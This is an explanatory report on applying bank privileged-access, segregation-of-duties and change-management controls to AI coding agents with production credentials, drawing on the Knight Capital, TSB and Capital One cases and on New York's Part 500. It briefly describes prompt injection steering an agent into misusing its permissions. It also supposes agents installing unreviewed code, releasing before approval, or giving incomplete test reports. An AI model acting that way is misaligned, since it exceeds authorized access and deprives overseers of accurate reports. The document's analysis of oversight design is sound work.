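# Bank access control rules applied to AI agents with production credentials

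## Three bank controls and the agents they now have to cover

Banks keep their records and move money with software, so anyone who can change that software can steal, or can destroy data or stop payments on purpose or by mistake. Banks limit that risk with three controls. They restrict who holds powerful access to their systems (privileged access), prevent any one person from both making and approving a sensitive change (segregation of duties), and put each change to software or settings through a fixed procedure before it goes live (change management). These controls were developed for human staff and for software that does the same thing each time it runs. AI agents, by contrast, use an AI model to choose actions and carry them out through software tools, with little or no human input at each step. Some agents now write and run code and hold credentials for live systems, so supervisors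 and banks have to work out how the three controls apply to them.

### What each control prevents

Engineers use "production" to mean the live systems that hold real customer data and move real money, as opposed to test systems. A production credential is a password, key, token or role that lets its holder read or change production. Some credentials allow only limited actions, such as looking up a balance. Privileged access lets the holder change systems, security settings or other accounts. The US General Services Administration (GSA) defines a privileged user as someone authorized to perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users cannot.

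The basic rule for all access is least privilege, which means an account gets only the permissions its task needs. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) writes the handbooks US bank examiners use. Its *Information Security* booklet (2016) lists what insiders can do with their access: alter data, delete production data and its backups, disrupt or destroy systems, take customer data for fraud, and extort the bank. To limit permissions, banks match them to job descriptions, have the personnel department report when someone moves or leaves, and run access reviews, which periodically check that every account still needs its permissions. Administrators can also keep a second account, with ordinary permissions, for routine work. FedRAMP's *Access Control*, part of the US government's security baseline for cloud services, requires this.

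A machine account (engineers also say service account or non-human identity) is an account that only software uses. For example, the program that totals a day's card payments overnight logs in to the database with one. The FFIEC glossary, in a copy at omb.report, defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, a machine, a software component or any other entity. Access control therefore already covers software, at least on paper, while the other two controls depend more on people.

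FFIEC describes segregation of duties as job design that takes "more than one person" to complete a critical or sensitive task. FDIC's *Risk Management Manual of Examination Policies* (2004) gives two reasons for requiring a second person. One person's work serves as proof of the other's accuracy, and fraud becomes much less likely. The difference between preventing error and preventing dishonesty matters once one of the two parties is a machine. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a widely used catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its entry on segregation of duties, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces, emphasizes dishonesty, because an insider who wants to abuse access needs an accomplice when duties are divided. The same entry keeps the staff who run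 access controls out of the audit function, so that nobody can both grant themselves a permission and erase the record of it.

Some of these controls make sense only for people. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996, last revised in October 2025) calls for employees in sensitive positions to be away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. The reasoning is that a wrongdoer must be continually present to keep most frauds hidden.

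Change management deals mainly with honest mistakes. As FFIEC describes it, the bank defines the purpose of a change, identifies every component it touches, tests it, gets the system owner's authorization in advance, prepares a way to reverse it (a rollback) and keeps an audit trail. If the bank skips the tests, a faulty change reaches customers. The change then stays live while engineers look for a repair if there is no rollback, and they may not know which change to look at if there is no audit trail.

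None of the three controls is enough on its own. If a bank requires a second person to approve every change but lets developers write to production directly, a developer in a hurry can skip the approval. NIST recognizes this dependence when it states that organizations enforce separation of duties through their account management and access controls. Restricting access is not enough either, because a bank may guard its release credential perfectly and still use it to install untested code. A full set of change records, with tests, approvals and a rollback plan, also proves little if one person filled in all of them.

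### What an examiner can do about a weak control

How firmly these controls bind a bank depends on the kind of text that contains them. Statutes, regulations and binding technical standards all have the force of law. The European Union uses binding technical standards for much of the detail of its digital resilience rules. A breach of any of these is a violation of law, and an examiner who finds one can require the bank to correct it.

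All three controls appear in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards*, whose legal force is harder to determine. The guidelines cover customer information at bank holding companies. The measures listed include access controls that admit only "authorized individuals", procedures for modifying systems, and dual control, segregation of duties and background checks for employees. A bank must consider whether each measure is appropriate and adopt those it concludes are. The Federal Reserve Board keeps the power to act under these guidelines. But two other federal supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), say in a joint rule in the Federal Register (2026) that they do not treat failure to follow guidelines as a violation of banking law.

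Guidance is weaker still. It sets out supervisory expectations, which are what a supervisor looks for in an examination. FFIEC's 2024 booklet on developing, acquiring and maintaining systems, which covers change management, gives examiners "fundamental examination expectations", according to NCUA's *Financial Regulators Update Examiner Guidance* (2024). But it imposes no new requirements on banks, according to the official notice that Compliance Alliance (2024) reproduces. Examiners can use such a booklet to decide what to ask for and to judge whether a bank's practice is prudent, but they cannot cite the bank for breaking it.

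A joint OCC and FDIC rule that took effect on November 2, 2026, changed what examiners can record as a finding. The mildest finding is a supervisory observation, an informal note of a weakness. The bank does not have to act on it or take it to its board of directors. A matter requiring attention is more serious. It goes to the board, and the bank must correct the problem. An examiner may issue one on either of two grounds. The first is that the bank has departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and the departure has caused material financial harm, or could reasonably be expected to cause such harm or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss. The second is that the bank has actually violated a banking law, though the agencies intend to use this ground only for substantive violations, such as systemic ones or ones with more than a minimal effect on customers.

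The most serious supervisory action is an enforcement order, which the agency issues, though the examiner's findings can supply the record for it. If an unsafe or unsound practice has done material financial harm or is likely to, the agency can order the bank to stop. It can also seek civil penalties for reckless or knowing conduct. The statute sets the penalty for reckless conduct at up to $25,000 a day, which agencies adjust for inflation. The FDIC can also end a bank's deposit insurance.

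The three controls fit poorly into this scheme because they are matters of process, and the two agencies want examiners to put material financial risk ahead of policies, process and documentation. Some commenters on the draft rule objected that weak procedures are an early sign of financial trouble, but the agencies replied that their supervisory experience did not support this. A serious risk of disruption through a bank's computer systems may still qualify as material, and the agencies name poor patching, the failure to install security updates, as a weakness that other controls may not make up for. They also lower the threshold for material harm as a bank's size, complexity and risk increase. At a small bank where nothing has gone wrong, a developer's unneeded write access to production might therefore lead only to an observation. The same access to a large bank's payments system, with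 no working rollback, could plausibly support a matter requiring attention. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve stayed out of the joint rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance.

### How a coding agent gets its access

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes, changes and runs software. A control program sends the AI model the task and some of the existing code, and the model returns a command, such as a search, an edit or a test run. The program carries out the command and sends back the result, and this cycle repeats until the model reports that the task is complete or a person stops it. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page from NIST's cybersecurity center, gives deploying code to production as an example of what agents do.

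The model in this loop cannot access a bank's systems by itself. The agent's access depends on the credentials available to the program that runs its commands, and that program usually gets them in three ways.

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use a developer's login. The agent runs in the developer's session on the developer's computer and can use whatever the developer can, including the code repository, keys saved on the disk, and production if the developer has access to it. The bank's systems cannot distinguish the agent from the developer, so their logs record the agent's commands under the developer's name, even though the developer may never have seen them.

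A bank may instead run the agent on a server under a machine account that other software already shares. Such accounts tend to accumulate permissions because each program needs different ones. The log shows which account acted, but not which program or who started it. To cut the agent off quickly, the bank has to stop everything else on that account as well.

The third way is to give the agent its own identity and permissions, and to name a person who answers for it. The bank can then distinguish the agent's actions from everyone else's in the log, and withdraw its access without disturbing anything else. It can also use just-in-time access, which grants a permission for one task and withdraws it when the task ends. This takes more work, and the standards for it are still unsettled. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft by Booth, Fisher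 and colleagues (2026), proposed a project on the subject. The draft asked how organizations should identify, authenticate and control agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that it drew more than 600 formal responses.

### A payments fix, with people

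Suppose a bank's payments software resends a transfer whenever the clearing network is slow to confirm it, and some customers pay twice. A small fix would make the software check, before resending, whether a payment with the same reference number has already gone out. At a bank that applies all three controls, the fix might proceed as follows.

| Step | Who does it | Credential |
| --- | --- | --- |
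| Ticket | An operations analyst describes the fault | Can look up payments, cannot change them |
| Writing | A developer writes the fix | Can edit a draft copy of the code and use the test system; no production credential |
| Testing | A build server runs automatic tests; the analyst then tries the fix by hand | A machine account and a login that both stop at the test system |
| Review | A second developer reads the code | Can approve code in the repository, which refuses an approval from the author |
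| Approval | The owner of the payments system agrees to the timing and the rollback plan | Can sign the change record, cannot edit code |
| Release | A release engineer installs the fix that evening | The release token, a production credential good for one evening; cannot edit code |

Five people handle a change of a few lines. Only one of them ever holds a credential that can change production, and that person cannot alter the code. To get a harmful change through, the developer would have to fool or recruit the reviewer, and then get the change past the owner and the engineer. The logs go to a separate store that none of the five can edit.

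The build server also computes a fingerprint of the finished package, a short code that changes if anything in the package does, and the release engineer checks it before installing. Without that check, the engineer might install a different version from the one the reviewer approved.

### The same fix, with an agent

Now the developer gives the ticket to a coding agent, which writes the code, runs the tests and holds the release token. The bank has kept every step on its list, and each can still leave a record, but at several steps the control relied on a separate person who is no longer there.

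The first control covers the author of a code change. A human author at the bank has passed a background check, signed a confidentiality agreement and can explain the code afterwards. If an agent works through a developer's login, the repository records the developer as the author of code they may not have read.

Testing is a weaker check when an agent writes both the fix and the tests. An agent might take "duplicate payment" to mean a payment with the same payer, payee and amount on the same day, rather than one with the same reference number. Its fix would then block the second payment when a customer pays a supplier for two equal invoices on the same day. The agent's tests would probably contain the same misreading, so the fix would pass. A human developer can make this mistake too, which is why the analyst tried the fix by hand. Without the analyst, nobody checks the fix independently,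 and an error can go unnoticed even if no one was dishonest.

Code review has a subtler gap, because if the agent has its own account, the repository treats the agent as the author and accepts the developer's approval. The record shows two parties even though the same person gave the instruction and approved the result. This problem already existed with simpler robots, and SLSA, a set of software supply chain security guidelines agreed on by the industry, addresses it in its list of threats. SLSA calls for two people to review every change, even one that a robot wrote, and for the organization to keep track of anyone who can both review code and control a robot account. A second AI agent as reviewer would not meet that wording or the stricter NIST option in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, which has two qualified individuals approve and implement a change. Those two must have the skill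 to tell whether the change matches what the bank approved, and they are accountable for it.

The system owner may still approve, but now reads a summary, a test report and a rollback plan that all come from the agent, so the documents can agree with each other and all be wrong. In the first run, they drew on the work of the analyst, the developer and the reviewer, so a mistake by one could show up as a disagreement with another.

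The damage can be greatest at release. Only the release engineer's credential could change production, and the release engineer could not edit code. The agent can do both. It can install a version that nobody reviewed, or install the right version before the owner has signed. This could happen without bad intent, for example if an installation failed and the agent made a quick edit and tried again.

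Routines for supervising people with powerful access also do not fit AI agents. An agent has no job description to check its permissions against, the personnel department will not report when it is retired, and it takes no two-week holiday during which a colleague might notice something odd. A bank could replace some of these checks, for instance by suspending the agent's credentials for a time and having a person do the work, but it would have to design the replacements itself.

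If the release engineer keeps the release token, the agent can produce bad code and tests that miss the fault, but the bank can still have the reviewer, the owner and the engineer check that code before it reaches customers. If the agent holds the token, the bank can preserve most of the original control by making the token work only for a package whose fingerprint has recorded approvals from two people, neither of whom directed the agent. If the agent's token can install any package, the approval requirement becomes an instruction that the agent may or may not follow.

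## Two failed software changes: Knight Capital in 2012 and TSB in 2018

Regulators investigated in detail the failed software releases at the US broker Knight Capital in 2012 and the British bank TSB in 2018. Neither involved AI. Knight's case is relevant to AI agents because the program that failed traded on its own and was subject to a rule meant to limit such programs. TSB's is relevant because the regulator also fined the executive responsible for the bank's technology.

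### How one missed server cost Knight $460 million

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Some of it went through SMARS, a program that split a customer's order (the parent) into smaller orders (the children) and sent those to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers, describes step by step how SMARS failed on August 1, 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

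That morning the New York Stock Exchange was opening a new program for small investors' orders, and Knight had written code so that its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To mark each order for the new function, Knight reused a yes-or-no flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A "yes" would start the new function on servers with the new code, but would start Power Peg on any server that still had only the old code.

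By then Power Peg no longer worked properly. It had once counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. If anything started it, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was full.

From July 27 Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, and a technician missed one. No second technician reviewed the work. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for releasing code, but there were none for this router. At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began emailing staff an error message that named the router and read "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

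When trading opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Knight's staff searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. The old version was safe only if nobody used the flag, and orders were still arriving with it set to "yes", so Power Peg started on those servers too.

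In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders, resulting in 4 million trades in 154 stocks for more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and in the other 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought. It lost more than $460 million. Other investors were also affected, as the price of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

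Knight did have safeguards, but none of them stopped the orders.

| Safeguard | Why the orders still went out |
| --- | --- |
| Checks on customers' orders before they reached the router | The fault arose inside the router, after these checks |
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not cover orders that came in before the opening for the opening auction, such as the 212 |
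| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | Nothing connected the limit to the router |
| A screen on which managers watched the firm's positions | It gave no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |

The SEC concluded that a written procedure for "a simple double-check" of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the incident. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

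### Limits outside the trading program

The SEC brought the case under Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which it had adopted in November 2010. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight paid $12 million, less than 3 percent of its loss, and had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and released software.

The rule covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their controls must block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, are clearly wrong in price or size, or appear to duplicate earlier ones. The controls must act before the order goes out, so Knight's screen, which showed positions after the trades, did not satisfy the rule. Knight's checks on incoming orders did not satisfy it either, because the firm had no adequate check where orders left the router for the market.

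The rule also requires the broker to keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for customers that are brokers themselves. The SEC was thinking of brokers who lent their exchange access to fast-trading customers, some of whom then traded without any check by the broker. The broker has to hold the controls because a customer who can raise or switch off a limit is not really subject to it.

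Each year the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive had signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, but the SEC did not accept this as the required certification.

The SEC's rule is finance's closest precedent for limiting software that acts by itself. A trading program commits a firm's money with no person approving each order, much as a coding agent with a release token can change a bank's systems with no person approving each command. The SEC made brokers put automatic limits between the program and the market, and made a top executive answer for those limits. It did not ban such programs or require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each action before it happens, which would have been impossible at the speed of automated trading.

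The European Union regulates trading programs as well as their orders. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, a firm must test a trading algorithm in an environment separate from production. A person designated by senior management must authorize its release and any substantial update. The firm also needs a kill function to immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. A kill function would probably have helped at Knight only if staff had also disconnected the router, because new orders kept going out. The SEC found that Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

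### The test that TSB skipped

TSB had about 5.2 million customers when it changed its computer systems. It had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds' platform, and its new Spanish owner, Sabadell, wanted to move the bank to a British version of Sabadell's own. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, built the new platform with the help of 85 outside suppliers. Over the weekend of April 20–22, 2018, TSB moved most of its operations and customer data across in one go, after which it was practically impossible to go back.

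Both of the regulators that supervise British banks investigated TSB. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) deals with how banks treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, deals with their safety and soundness.

TSB had tested the new platform extensively to check that it worked as required and could handle the expected number of users. The platform ran in two data centres at once, so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test them under load while both were running. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2022), in the weeks before the move TSB accepted SABIS's proposal to test only one. TSB made this decision informally, did not document it and did not refer it to senior management.

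The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) explains how this happened. Some services were already live on the platform, and testing both centres might have disrupted them. TSB considered that risk but not the risk of skipping the test, because it regarded the choice as purely technical. Other tests ran late, and TSB finished testing only the day before its board met to decide on the move. The board had a 972-page memo that included signed statements from executives that their parts of the bank were ready.

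The data moved successfully, but errors in how the two data centres worked together locked customers out of internet and mobile banking. Many then telephoned or went to a branch, where other faults slowed the service. The FCA thinks the skipped test would probably have found the problem. The PRA says only that TSB lost an opportunity to find some of the errors.

The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and all 550 branches, and TSB was not back to normal until December 10, 2018. By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. The FCA fined the bank £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, for a total of £48.65 million. According to the Bank of England, the total would have been £69.5 million if TSB had not settled.

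### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

Since March 2016, the Senior Managers regime has required UK banks to have a named person who answers for each important function. The bank sets out that person's responsibilities in writing, and the regulators approve the appointment. The manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the rules. If it breaks them, the manager is liable only if the regulator finds that the manager's own conduct fell short of what was reasonable.

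At TSB, chief information officer Carlos Abarca was responsible for technology, the migration and the relationship with SABIS. He had run SABIS's Spanish company before joining the bank. On April 5, 2018, SABIS told him in a letter that it was confident the platform was ready, though some tests remained. It cited confirmations from its most important suppliers, but most of those confirmations also listed unfinished tests or tasks. Abarca did not ask for an update. The board's papers did not include the letter. In one paragraph of a signed statement, Abarca told the board he was satisfied that it could rely on SABIS's confirmation.

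The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes these assurances as partly "statements of good intention or expectations" rather than fact. The PRA also criticized Abarca for not having TSB formally reassess SABIS after the services that went live early ran into trouble. It set his fine at 15 percent of his annual income, or £116,600, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. It did not find that he had acted dishonestly or recklessly. It held that a senior manager cannot outsource responsibility, even to a supplier in the same group.

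### Who answers for an agent in the UK

UK authorities have applied this existing regime to AI agents. In late 2025 the FCA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it would rely on existing rules, including the Senior Managers regime, according to the law firm BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. The committee concluded that the FCA and PRA were doing too little about AI, according to another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers need when AI could cause harm. The Bank of England replied in April 2026 that the PRA had kept existing regulation flexible and effective. It also rejected the committee's description of its approach as "wait-and-see", according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

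The FCA's board had meanwhile asked Sheldon Mills to review the long-term effects of AI on consumer finance. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, found that no firm wanted to change the accountability model, and agreed that the Senior Managers regime still applied. But the review expects accountability to become harder to trace as AI systems do more by themselves, especially where models change over time and come from outside suppliers. It describes five roles for the human:

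- an operator uses AI as a tool
- a collaborator plans and acts together with it
- a consultant gets recommendations from it and decides
- an approver authorizes actions that the AI has prepared
- an observer monitors an AI that acts within agreed limits

Mills thinks existing rules work well when the human is an operator, collaborator or consultant, but less well when the human only approves or observes. A developer whose coding agent holds a release token is close to an observer. Mills recommended guidance on how accountability should work as firms delegate more.

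Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, went further in her speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that regulators' frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic. She suggested that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be needed. She also asked whether markets needed kill switches to limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Her examples were cyberattacks, trading and payments, and she did not discuss agents that release a bank's own software.

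The FCA published its expectations for firms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* on November 24, 2026. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA reminded firms that they and their senior managers keep their regulatory obligations when they use agents. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA worries most about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Firms must determine which of these activities need authorization.

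It is therefore fairly clear who is responsible for an agent, but less clear what that person has to do beforehand. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, objected that the examples do little to clarify what regulators expect (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Abarca's case suggests that if an agent damaged a bank's systems, the PRA would probably want to know whether the responsible manager had checked what the agent could reach and what would stop it, or had taken the supplier's word for it.

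### Lessons for agents that release code

A bank that lets an agent release code could copy the structure of the Market Access Rule by putting the limits in a release system that the agent cannot edit. That system would check approvals, refuse any package that changed systems outside the ticket, and install each release on a few servers first. A separate program could compare the payments leaving the bank with those customers had requested, and withdraw the agent's credential if the numbers diverged. Knight had no such comparison between the orders entering its router and those leaving it.

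The bank should also cut off access before anyone looks for the cause. Knight's staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading and made the losses worse. An agent assigned to fix its own faulty release could make the same mistake much faster.

Software may be better than people at catching an error like the missed server. A program can compare eight servers in seconds after every release, while a technician may forget to check. But a separate program should make the comparison, for the same reason that an agent should not be the only tester of its own code.

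The TSB failure is more relevant to the evidence people see before they approve a release. An agent's report that all tests passed may be accurate about the tests that ran but omit one that never ran. The bank can instead have the test system produce the results alongside the list of planned tests, and require a person to sign off on any that were skipped. If a change cannot be rolled back, as at TSB, the bank has good reason to leave the release credential with a person.

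A bank cannot test an AI agent as fully as Knight could have tested Power Peg, whose code was the same on every run. The SEC noted that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the missing count. An agent may choose different commands each time it does the same task, so nobody can list its actions in advance. A bank can run the agent a thousand times on a test system and learn how often it goes wrong there, but the next real task may include something that none of those runs did. The bank therefore has to rely more on the limits around an agent than it would with ordinary software.

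Those limits are also harder to set. A program can compare an order's price and size with preset numbers, but no such number shows how dangerous a software change is, since deleting one line can do more harm than adding a thousand. A bank can limit when a release happens and how many servers it reaches, but someone still has to read the change to judge whether it is right, and an agent can write code faster than people can review it.

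## Machine accounts: the Capital One breach and New York's rule on privileged accounts

The damage an agent can do to a bank depends first on what its account can access, because that limit holds whatever the agent decides to do. In 2019, an intruder took over a machine account to which Capital One, a large US bank, had given too much access. New York's cybersecurity regulation includes such accounts in its definition of privileged access, which also fits an agent that can release code.

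### What the firewall's account could reach

Capital One had moved much of its computing to a public cloud, where it ran a firewall that filtered traffic to its web applications. The firewall worked under a role, a kind of machine account that gives a program temporary credentials instead of a stored password. A mistake in the firewall's settings let an outsider, Paige Thompson, obtain those credentials.

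According to the July 2019 criminal complaint against Thompson, the role could list the bank's more than 700 storage folders and copy files, including credit card applications, from those it had permission to read. A firewall inspects web traffic and has no obvious need to read stored applications.

The breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, according to ORX, an association that tracks operational losses at financial firms. It exposed the Social Security numbers of about 140,000 credit card customers, as Ken Chase reports in *OCC Ends 2020 Capital One Consent Order*. A jury convicted Thompson in 2022.

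The storage system released the files to Thompson without an employee's password because the bank had given the role permission to read them. A narrower role would not have kept Thompson out of the firewall, but it would have left much less to copy.

An agent's account carries the same risk, and an attacker may not need a mistake in the settings to exploit it. Coding agents read tickets, web pages and other people's code, where an attacker can plant text that steers the agent into misusing its permissions, which security researchers call prompt injection. If the attack works, the damage depends on what the agent's credentials allow.

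### What the OCC penalized

In August 2020 the OCC fined Capital One's two banks $80 million. In its *Consent Order* (2020), whose findings the banks neither admitted nor denied, the OCC found that in or around 2015 Capital One failed to set up effective risk assessment before moving to the cloud. It then failed to manage cloud risks properly, with faults in its network security controls, controls against data leaving the bank and handling of alerts. Internal audit missed numerous weaknesses and did not effectively report the ones it found to the board's audit committee. When audit raised certain concerns, the board failed to hold management to account.

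The OCC (2020) added in its news release that the bank had been slow to correct the problems, but credited it for notifying customers and for its remedial work.

The OCC's order does not mention the firewall's role or its permissions, so it is a weak precedent for penalizing a bank over an over-permissioned machine account, even though the breach is a good example of one. The closest findings concern the controls that should have revealed the risk beforehand or stopped the data from leaving.

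Capital One agreed to give the OCC a plan to improve its cloud risk management, internal control testing and internal audit, ORX reports. The Federal Reserve gave the bank's board 90 days to submit a plan for better risk management and protection of customer data, according to Banking Dive. Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020) describes the OCC's actions as the first significant penalty against a bank over a data breach or the information security guidelines. The OCC ended its order in 2022 after deciding that the bank had made enough progress.

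It is unclear whether the OCC would reach the same result today. It based the penalty on the interagency security guidelines and on a finding of unsafe or unsound practices. Since November 2026, an OCC rule has tied that term to actual or likely material financial harm. Capital One reported spending more than $100 million on its response to the breach, a small part of its annual profit, but the rule sets a lower threshold for large and complex banks.

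### New York's definition of a privileged account

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) enforces a binding cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, that directly addresses machine accounts. In 2017 it was the first of its kind in the country, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Updates Financial Services Cybersecurity Regulation to Address AI Risks* (2024). It covers state-chartered banks, New York branches of foreign banks, insurers and licensed virtual currency firms, among others, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026). It generally does not cover national banks such as Capital One.

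The current text comes from the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023). A single failure to meet an obligation counts as a violation. Each April, the firm's top executive and its chief information security officer must certify that the firm materially complied during the previous year, or state where it did not.

The amendment defines a privileged account as "any authorized user account or service account" that can perform security-relevant functions ordinary users may not, such as adding, changing or removing other accounts, or changing system configurations. Some organizations define the term differently. The University at Albany's *Privileged Account Standard*, for example, excludes service accounts used by applications, scripts or automated processes.

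New York's test depends on what the account can do, so it does not matter whether a person, a fixed program or an AI model chooses the commands. If an agent's release token can install new code on a payments system, the account behind the token almost certainly qualifies as privileged, because it can change how the system works and ordinary users cannot. A bank would have a better argument that the account is not privileged if the token only let the agent ask a separate release system to install a package that two people had already approved. The release system's own account would then hold most of the privilege.

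### Section 500.7 applied to an agent

Section 500.7 sets out how firms must manage access. Even the smallest firms, which are exempt from much of Part 500, have to follow it. Firms can apply most of its duties to an agent without much difficulty.

| Duty | For an agent with a release token |
| --- | --- |
| Limit a privileged account to what the user's job needs | The token can install packages on the payments system and do nothing else |
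| Limit the number of privileged accounts | The bank lists the agents that can release code and justifies each one |
| Use privileged accounts only for functions that require them | The agent writes and tests the fix without the token, and gets it only for the release |
| Review all access at least once a year and remove what is no longer necessary | The bank closes the accounts of agents that have finished their work |
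| Disable or secure any means of controlling devices remotely | The agent cannot open a session on a production server except by a secured route |
| End access promptly after departures | The bank cancels the token when it retires the agent |

The third duty is especially useful because it bars a bank from leaving the release token on the agent's server all day in case the agent needs it. Just-in-time access is the obvious way to comply.

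The first duty is harder to apply to an agent because it refers to the user's job. A firewall's job is narrow and stays the same, so Capital One could have worked out in advance what access the firewall's role needed. An agent's job is whatever the bank assigns to it. If the job is to fix one fault, the token should work for one package on one evening, but the same rule could justify access to all of the payments software all year if the job is to maintain it. The regulation does not settle how broadly a bank may define the job.

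The duty to limit the number of privileged accounts could also encourage a bank to have its agents share one. Giving ten agents separate accounts adds ten to the count instead of one, even though separate accounts are easier to trace and cut off. The regulation sets no maximum, so a bank can defend the higher number, but it should expect to explain it.

A yearly review suits employees, who usually stay in a job for more than a year. A bank may create an agent for a one-day task, and its account could then sit unused for months before the review. The review can also miss a change in the agent itself. If the supplier replaces the underlying AI model, the agent behaves differently but its account keeps the same name and permissions. Part 500 requires a new risk assessment when a change in technology materially changes the firm's risk, but someone has to notice that the new model has that effect.

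A similar problem arises when a developer leaves. The bank will close the developer's own account, but an agent the developer set up may keep running under a different one. The bank can prevent this by recording who is responsible for each agent and, when that person leaves, suspending the agent's access until someone else takes over.

Large firms have extra duties. A firm counts as large if it has at least $20 million in annual revenue and, together with its affiliates, has more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in revenue. It must monitor privileged access activity, automatically block commonly used passwords and run a privileged access management system. Such a system typically stores powerful credentials, lends them out for a limited time and records their use. The requirement to run one took effect on May 1, 2025, according to *PAM at the center of 23 NYCRR Part 500 compliance*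 (2026), published by Delinea, which sells these systems.

The monitoring duty matters most for AI agents, but smaller firms have no exact equivalent. Most of them must monitor "authorized users", which the regulation defines as any employee, contractor, agent or other person who takes part in the business. "Agent" here has the older legal meaning of someone who acts for the firm. The regulation defines a person as an individual or an entity such as a company, so an AI agent does not qualify. A mid-sized insurer could therefore have a clear duty to monitor the developer's activity but no clear duty to monitor the AI agent's.

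Section 500.7 also has no rule on segregation of duties, so a bank could do everything in the table and still let one agent write, test and release the payments fix. Section 500.8 requires written procedures for secure development of a firm's own software, and a bank could use those to require a second approver.

### Two-factor login for something without a phone

Multi-factor authentication fits agents less well than anything in section 500.7. It requires at least two of three kinds of proof: something the user knows, such as a password; something the user has, such as a phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. Section 500.12 requires it for "any individual" who accesses a firm's systems.

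An agent that logs in under its own machine account is not an individual in the ordinary sense, so the requirement probably does not apply to it. If the agent uses a developer's login instead, the developer may confirm the login by phone in the morning, and the agent may then act in that session all day. The bank would have followed the rule, but the morning check is no evidence that the developer chose any of the later commands.

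The smallest firms follow a different version of the rule, which requires multi-factor authentication for all privileged accounts except service accounts that "prohibit interactive login", meaning that nobody can open a session and enter commands. This exception suits a program that totals card payments overnight. A coding agent works one command at a time, as a person would in an interactive session. If its account permits such sessions, the exception does not apply and the agent needs a second factor.

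A bank can easily give an agent a second authentication factor, but it may add little security. If the bank keeps the agent's password and the program that generates its one-time codes on the same server, anyone who breaks into that server gets both. It would be safer to have a person confirm each release on a phone, or to issue a token that works from only one server and expires within an hour. Part 500 allows the chief information security officer to approve such substitutes in writing if they are reasonably equivalent or more secure, and requires the officer to review them at least once a year.

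### New York's enforcement and its statements on AI

DFS took its first enforcement action under Part 500 in July 2020, over a data breach at a title insurer. A case more relevant to privileged accounts came in 2023, when the consumer lender OneMain Financial paid $4.25 million to settle. DFS had found, among other failings, that local administrators shared accounts and could keep using a default password. Shared accounts make it hard to tell which administrator or AI agent acted.

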